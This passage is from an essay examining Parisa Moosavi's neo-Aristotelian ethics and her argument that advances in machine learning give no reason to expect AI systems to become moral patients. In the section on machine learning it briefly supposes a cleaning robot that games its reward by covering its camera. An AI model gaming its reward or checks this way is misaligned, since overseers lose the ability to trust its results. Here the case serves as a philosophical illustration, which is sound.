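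Elizabeth Barnes, by contrast, argues that a disability is a way of being different that is not bad in itself. Deaf people miss some goods but have others, such as growing up with a signed language, and much of the harm that goes with a disability depends on how society treats it. Moosavi's account leaves room for this view because she doesn't judge everyone by the standard of the typical human. A deaf person's body and social life could in principle be arranged so that deafness was not a defect in that person. Moosavi calls these points rudimentary and doesn't claim to have shown that Barnes is right.

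The account might still distinguish between deaf people in a way that Barnes would not welcome. Moosavi notes that if a tiger lacked every part that specifically serves night vision, night vision would not be a natural good in that tiger. By the same reasoning, a person with none of the parts that serve hearing would not be defective for being deaf, but a deaf person with most of those parts intact might be, even if the two lived equally well. It is odd that losing more of a system could remove the defect.

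### Natural facts that science does not reveal

In her 2022 paper, Moosavi asks why natural goodness should count as natural. Jay Odenbaugh thinks that moral properties can be natural only if scientists can study them, but neo-Aristotelians deny that science can tell us everything relevant about human nature. Jonathan Dancy and Lott read neo-Aristotelians as basing morality on human nature while staying neutral about whether moral facts are natural. Moosavi remarks that such a view would be better called "naturist", since human nature might turn out to involve an immortal soul.

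Moosavi thinks that Odenbaugh's requirement confuses what a fact is with how we learn about it. The confusion is understandable, because no one has found a good definition of "natural". Limiting the word to things we can touch would exclude quarks, and limiting it to features of the world before humans would exclude being human. Many philosophers therefore settle for calling a fact natural if it is the kind that scientists investigate. Others start with facts that involve no values and ask whether those can explain moral facts. Neo-Aristotelians fail both tests, because they think we know our own life-form partly from the inside and their idea of human nature includes values from the beginning.

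For Moosavi, both tests are ways of asking whether morality resembles something we already accept as natural. Neo-Aristotelians can ask this too, but they start with living things. Nobody disputes that facts about oaks are natural, and we wouldn't start to if it turned out that we knew some of them without observation, or that some were about what is good in an oak. So a fact can be natural even if we don't learn it through science.

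### From oaks to ethics

Moosavi reconstructs the neo-Aristotelian argument as follows:

1. Plants and animals are natural.
2. Judgments of what is naturally good in them are grounded in their nature.
3. So these judgments are natural.
4. Judgments of what is naturally good in humans are of the same kind.
5. So those judgments are natural too.
6. Moral judgments are judgments of what is naturally good in humans.
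7. So moral judgments are natural.

Someone who believes that only the facts of physics are natural could reject the starting point. Moosavi admits neo-Aristotelians have no answer to such a person, but thinks they aim only to show that morality fits into the world as we already understand it.

A more serious doubt is whether an oak's nature really makes anything in it good. Moosavi cites Thompson's argument about how we recognize living things, along with the earlier work on functions and organisms. But Moosavi's own 2018 objection still applies to Thompson's argument, and Lewens now makes a similar point. Life-forms may be only a way of organizing the huge variety of living things, with nothing in nature corresponding to them.

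Lewens illustrates this with an embryologist who sees sperm and eggs develop in a bewildering number of ways and makes sense of them by assuming that there are life-forms. Lockhart and Lott reply that the embryologist must have assumed this already, because calling something an egg gives it a part in the life of some kind of organism. They also show that biologists make statements of Thompson's kind. Experts on the monarch butterfly write that all monarchs go through five larval stages, though they also report studies in which more than 90% died as eggs or larvae. These examples help Moosavi, whose own hard cases came mostly from medicine. But they show only that biologists describe species this way, not that biologists think reaching the fifth stage is good for a caterpillar.

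The same reply is a problem for the modal-explanatory account. If we need an idea of the life-form to recognize a leg or a hop, we can't find out how well Hopper is doing by looking at Hopper alone. Moosavi could again separate what a fact is from how we learn about it. She could answer that facts about Hopper settle whether it is doing well, even though knowing about other animals helps us see what it is doing.

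The step from animals to humans is harder to defend. Neo-Aristotelians rely on practical reason to answer both McDowell's example of the reasoning wolf and the critics who bring up infanticide and prejudice. Moosavi sees that they could then lose the comparison with oaks, because "human being" would seem to mean just "rational agent". To keep the comparison, they treat practical reason as a natural capacity of our species, like sight. What counts as good eyesight varies between species, and what counts as good reasoning could differ for another rational species.

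Moosavi concedes that the comparison with sight is limited, because judging that someone reasons badly bears on what they ought to do, while judging that they see badly does not. The concession is a large one, since critics such as Derek Parfit doubt that moral facts are natural because of their bearing on what we ought to do. If facts about oaks and eyes have no such bearing, the fact that they are natural doesn't show whether this bearing is natural too. Moosavi says that neo-Aristotelians still need an account of human action that closes this gap, and claims only that they have a distinctive argument for naturalism, not that the argument succeeds.

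### Does each person get their own standard?

In the 2022 argument, what is good in an organism depends on its life-form, but on the modal-explanatory account it depends on the individual. Moosavi mentions this difference in a footnote and believes that neo-Aristotelian naturalism can still achieve its aims with the individual version. *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism in light of the modal explanatory account*, a student thesis from the University of Gothenburg, is more doubtful. It concludes that Moosavi avoids anti-individualism but may have to accept a kind of moral relativism to answer what Woodcock calls the indeterminacy objection.

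Woodcock objects that once neo-Aristotelians make human flourishing depend on practical reason, they can no longer use their theory to determine which traits are virtues. Moosavi accepts that they can't and leaves the question to ordinary moral argument. This matters more because the answer may not be the same for everyone. A swindler's skills, habits and friendships might all have developed around deceit, much as Hopper's body developed around hopping. If this gives the swindler a separate standard, honesty might be no more of a good in the swindler than forelegs are in Hopper.

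Moosavi can reply that deceit, to be good in the swindler, would have to serve other things that are good in the swindler and not just fit the rest of the swindler's life. If reasoning well is good in every human being, and nobody who reasons well lives by deceit, then deceit can't become good however well someone adapts to it. In the 2020 paper, Moosavi also allows that virtues could support one another without helping anyone survive. But this reply requires the same standards of reasoning for everyone, and Moosavi can't get these from the human life-form without returning to the standard account. Moosavi welcomes the idea that different people could have different forms, each with its own standards, and applies it to deafness but doesn't say whether it extends to honesty.

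## The work on AI: whether intelligent machines will have a good of their own

Moosavi gave a second talk at the University of Toronto in January 2020, called *If Non-Sentient Organisms Can Have Rights, Why Can't Robots?* Philosophers who thought that robots might one day deserve rights had mostly discussed whether robots could become sentient or self-aware. But some environmental ethicists believe that non-sentient things such as trees and ecosystems can matter morally because they have a good of their own. Moosavi considered whether the same might be true of robots, and argued that the comparison fails and that a robot without sentience has no better claim to rights than a toaster or a bicycle.

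The 2023 paper, *Will Intelligent Machines Become Moral Patients?*, takes up the prospects of future AI systems. A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake and can be wronged. If you scratch a borrowed car, you wrong its owner, not the car. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only something with a good of its own can be a moral patient.
2. Ordinary artifacts, such as toasters, have no good of their own.
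3. Intelligent machines differ from ordinary artifacts in being able to improve through machine learning.
4. We have no reason to expect that advances in machine learning will bring them closer to having a good of their own.
5. So we have no reason to expect that they will become moral patients.

Moosavi accepts that a machine could in principle be a moral patient, but concludes that progress in AI gives us no more reason to expect this than progress in toasters would.

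The least controversial part is the requirement that a moral patient have a good of its own. A thing has such a good if it can fare well or badly independently of anyone else's purposes, and it is hard to see how we could wrong something for which nothing is good or bad. Meeting the requirement isn't enough to make something a moral patient, though, since one can agree that acid harms a fungus and still see no moral reason to spare the fungus.

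It seems obvious that toasters have no good of their own, but philosophers have found it hard to say why. Moosavi addresses this question in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* (2024), which is about artifacts in general and does not discuss machine learning.

### Trees, knives and sheep

We say that watering a tree is good for it, and that washing a chef's knife by hand is good for the knife. Biocentrists, who hold that every living thing matters morally, think the statement about the tree is literally true. They argue that a tree's parts work together toward goals such as growth, so whatever helps them do this is good for the tree. But a knife's parts work together too, with a curved blade that lets it rock on the board and a sharp edge that makes fine cuts. If working toward a goal is enough to have interests, the knife has them too, which most people find absurd.

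Gary Varner, a biocentrist, argued that a knife has no good of its own because natural selection did not produce it. Moosavi doesn't see why a thing's origin should decide whether it can fare well or badly. Biologists can now design organisms, and it seems we can harm these as easily as any others. Conversely, clay crystals can copy themselves in a way that meets the conditions for natural selection, but nobody thinks they have interests.

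Moosavi prefers Paul Taylor's 1986 suggestion that a machine's goals are derivative, while a living thing's goals are original. John Basl and Ronald Sandler objected that this distinction doesn't separate organisms from artifacts. Farm animals exist because people wanted to use them, but a broken leg is still bad for a sheep. A person's goals may come from their parents' plans, but they are still the person's own.

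Moosavi answers that what matters is what makes something a goal, not how a thing came to have it. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air. Carrying people is its function only because that is what people want from it. If an identical car came into existence by chance in a world without people, it could still do all three things, but it wouldn't be supposed to do any of them, and a breakdown wouldn't be a failure. An oak's roots would still be for absorbing water in a world without people. A Merino sheep is a mixed case. Breeders gave it long wool for making cloth, so its wool has a function that depends on people, but its heart and legs serve the sheep.

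These examples rely on a looser version of the welfare condition from 2019, on which a thing has a function only if someone or something benefits from what it does. Some functions of an oak's parts don't depend on the interests of anything outside the oak, so the oak itself must benefit from them. A car's functions benefit us, so they give us no reason to think that anything is good for the car. Moosavi also borrows the philosopher Daniel Nicholson's observation that it makes sense to ask what a car is for, or what an oak's roots or leaves are for, but it is odd to ask what the oak itself is for.

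Moosavi links this view of functions to the earlier work on organisms by citing the 2019 paper as one defence of it. The independence condition, which excluded the carburetor in 2020, does not appear in the 2024 paper, but the two ideas are very close.

A critic might call the argument circular, since it finds interests in organisms by using a concept of function that already assumes a beneficiary. Moosavi replies that philosophers of biology accept or reject that concept for reasons unrelated to whether trees have interests. The concept also leaves open who the beneficiary is, so Moosavi still has to show that the benefit goes to the organism. When Foot's honeybee dances, the hive benefits and the bee may not, and Fitzpatrick thinks that all biological functions serve the replication of genes. Moosavi needs only some functions to benefit the organism, and a bee's gut is a better candidate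 than its dance. Someone who agrees with Fitzpatrick will reject even that, and Moosavi admits that the argument depends on whether the value-based view of functions is correct.

The 2024 conclusion also doesn't fully support the argument about AI. A car's functions give us no reason to think that it has a good of its own, but something else about it still might. It is hard to imagine what that would be in a car. An intelligent machine has more features that might give us a reason, such as desires and perhaps experiences, so the comparison with cars can't settle the matter on its own.

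### What machine learning changes

Nobody can write out a complete set of rules for recognizing a face, so developers use machine learning. They choose a measure of success, such as the share of faces a system identifies correctly, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its score. The system can end up with abilities that its developers could not have programmed by hand. According to the summary in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026), Moosavi claims that this doesn't bring AI closer to having a good of its own.

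The account of cars suggests why, although applying it to trained systems is an inference. Suppose a company trains a system to block spam. If the system lets spam through, it fails by the company's standard. If the company later decides to collect spam for research and wants only spam let through, the same behaviour becomes a success. As with a car, what counts as the system doing well depends on what people want from it. Drought, by contrast, is bad for an oak whatever people want from oaks.

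Training does differ from ordinary engineering in one relevant way, since a trained system can learn to pursue something nobody wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that gets a higher score the less dirt its camera detects might learn to cover the camera. Covering the camera doesn't serve any of our ends, so if it is one of the robot's ends, it isn't derivative in Moosavi's sense.

Moosavi could answer with an example she takes from Mark Bedau. A stick floating down a river gets stuck against a rock, and the backwash it creates keeps it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but the stick isn't there to create the backwash and gains nothing from it. In the same way, we can explain why the robot covers its camera without supposing that this does the robot any good. The robot is far more flexible than a stick, and it may show the pattern that Walsh calls purposive invariance. But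 Moosavi already held in 2020 that this pattern doesn't make a goal good for the thing that pursues it.

This reply works for the robot, but it shows how much depends on the claim about biology. A sceptic can describe an oak in the same way, as something that tends to grow and stay alive without this doing it any good. Moosavi answers that biologists can't talk about roots and hearts as they do without assuming that something benefits. Engineers don't seem to need that assumption for a spam filter, but they might need it for a machine that found its own fuel, repaired itself and kept running long after its makers had lost interest in it. If they did, Moosavi's principles would support the claim that the machine had a good of its own. Such a machine wouldn't have to be very intelligent, which fits the view that making machines more intelligent wouldn't give them a good of their own.

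Moosavi's degree in AI may explain why the paper looks at how these systems learn as well as what they can do. This is a guess, and the York fellowship in AI ethics is an equally likely explanation.

### Basl's machines with interests

Basl reached a similar practical conclusion for very different reasons in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn’t Care About (Yet)* (2014). He accepted that machines have interests just because they work toward goals. He called these teleo interests, to distinguish them from psychological interests, which require the capacity to have attitudes, such as disliking pain. Basl argued that we had no evidence that the machines of the time were conscious. Even if they had attitudes, we couldn't know what these were, so nobody could blame us for ignoring them. He thought we could ignore their teleo interests too.

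Moosavi objects that Basl doesn't ask who benefits from reaching a goal. The goal of an exercise routine may be to make someone fitter, but the person benefits, not the routine. Moosavi also thinks Basl gives weak reasons for ignoring machines' interests. In 2014 he said that we normally use machines as their makers intended, and that our psychological interests always take precedence over a machine's teleo interests. But people sometimes use machines for other things, and if machines have interests, it isn't clear why our slightest whim should outweigh them.

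In a 2019 book, Basl imagined the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies. He thinks she has no obligation to spare them, and concludes that their interests don't matter morally. Moosavi agrees that she has no such obligation but points out that this could equally be because the machines have no interests at all.

Basl's view has the advantage of treating oaks and knives alike, and it doesn't need the disputed idea that functions presuppose something of value. But he has to say that knives have interests, and he concludes that an oak's interests, like a knife's, don't matter morally. Moosavi avoids the claim about knives and leaves open whether oaks matter morally.

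### If a machine were conscious

A machine that could suffer would have a good of its own no matter how people had made it, because suffering would be bad for it whatever they wanted it to do. This is the hardest case for Moosavi. Basl accepts it, and writes that a machine with experiences, emotions and moral agency like ours would be our moral equal. But he thinks some kinds of consciousness wouldn't be enough to give a machine a good of its own. If a machine could see colours but had no reaction to them, we wouldn't harm it by showing it a red square and then leaving it in darkness.

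Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that there could be AI systems that do not differ from human beings in any morally relevant way. Such systems would deserve similar moral consideration, and we would probably have extra obligations to them because we created them. They also propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and that a being's body or internal design matters only through its effect on these properties.

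Moosavi can accept that such beings are possible. The 2020 talk drew its conclusion only about machines without sentience, and the 2023 paper allows that a machine could be a moral patient in principle. The Merino sheep supports the objection, since it has a good of its own even though breeders shaped it for our use. Moosavi's reply is about what we should expect. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument is about possible machines, and it doesn't follow that better learning methods will produce such a machine.

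The reply is fair about learning, but consciousness might depend on a system's architecture. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers a hypothetical AI called Antony, who would count as conscious according to a leading scientific theory. Anyone who gives that theory some credence should give some credence to Antony's being conscious. The paper cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted, or leaned toward accepting, consciousness in future AI systems, while about 22% rejected it or leaned toward rejecting it.

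We can't learn from a survey whether anyone will build a conscious machine. But to show that we have no reason to expect one, Moosavi would have to argue either that theories of this kind are wrong or that nobody is likely to build a system like Antony. Showing that learning as such doesn't lead to consciousness isn't enough, because engineers might design the relevant architecture for other reasons, or training might produce the relevant features as a by-product.

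The comparison with toasters is also less reassuring here. AI developers often try to reproduce what a mind does, while people who improve toasters do not. In human beings, the abilities these developers reproduce go together with consciousness. Machines may have the abilities without being conscious, so this is weak evidence of consciousness, but there is no similar evidence for toasters.

### Desires without consciousness

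Some philosophers think that a machine could fare well or badly without being conscious. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 that some existing AI systems already can. They appeal to theories on which it is good for you to get what you want, or to have certain things such as knowledge, whether or not you feel anything. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that they have not shown that consciousness is unnecessary. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats agency as a possible basis for being a moral patient but concedes that it is more controversial than consciousness. A system that could both suffer and pursue its own goals would very plausibly be a moral patient.

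The AI agents of 2026 can plan, act on their own and discuss their own moral standing at length, but greater capability of this kind does not affect Moosavi's premises. An agent that plans better to finish a user's task is still pursuing an end that depends on the user. Her premise about machine learning would be in doubt if training gave agents desires whose satisfaction was good for them, which is why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument matters. *Artificial Persons* (2026) raises a different possibility. It adopts John Rawls's idea that a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and argues that AI systems without sentience could in principle have both. Moosavi can accept that as a possibility too. But if these capacities are enough, a system might acquire them by learning, and that would make it harder to maintain that advances in learning are irrelevant.

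Moosavi returned to the subject on March 28, 2024, in *AI as Moral Patient*, a panel at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics with Karina Vold and Joshua Skorburg. There still seems to be little published discussion of the 2023 paper. Pasandi and Pasandi give it one sentence, in a survey of work on which artificial beings could be moral patients. They object that every established criterion requires access to a being's inner states, which we can't get for AI. They would rather base moral consideration on the relationships people form with AI systems, such as the companion app Replika, whose users reported emotional dependence and grief.

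Their objection doesn't really apply to Moosavi's criterion, since an oak can have a good of its own without having any inner states to verify. In her 2020 talk, Moosavi had also set aside arguments about how our treatment of robots affects us, calling them indirect. A person who grieves for a companion app may well have a complaint against the company that changed it, but it doesn't follow that the company has wronged the app.
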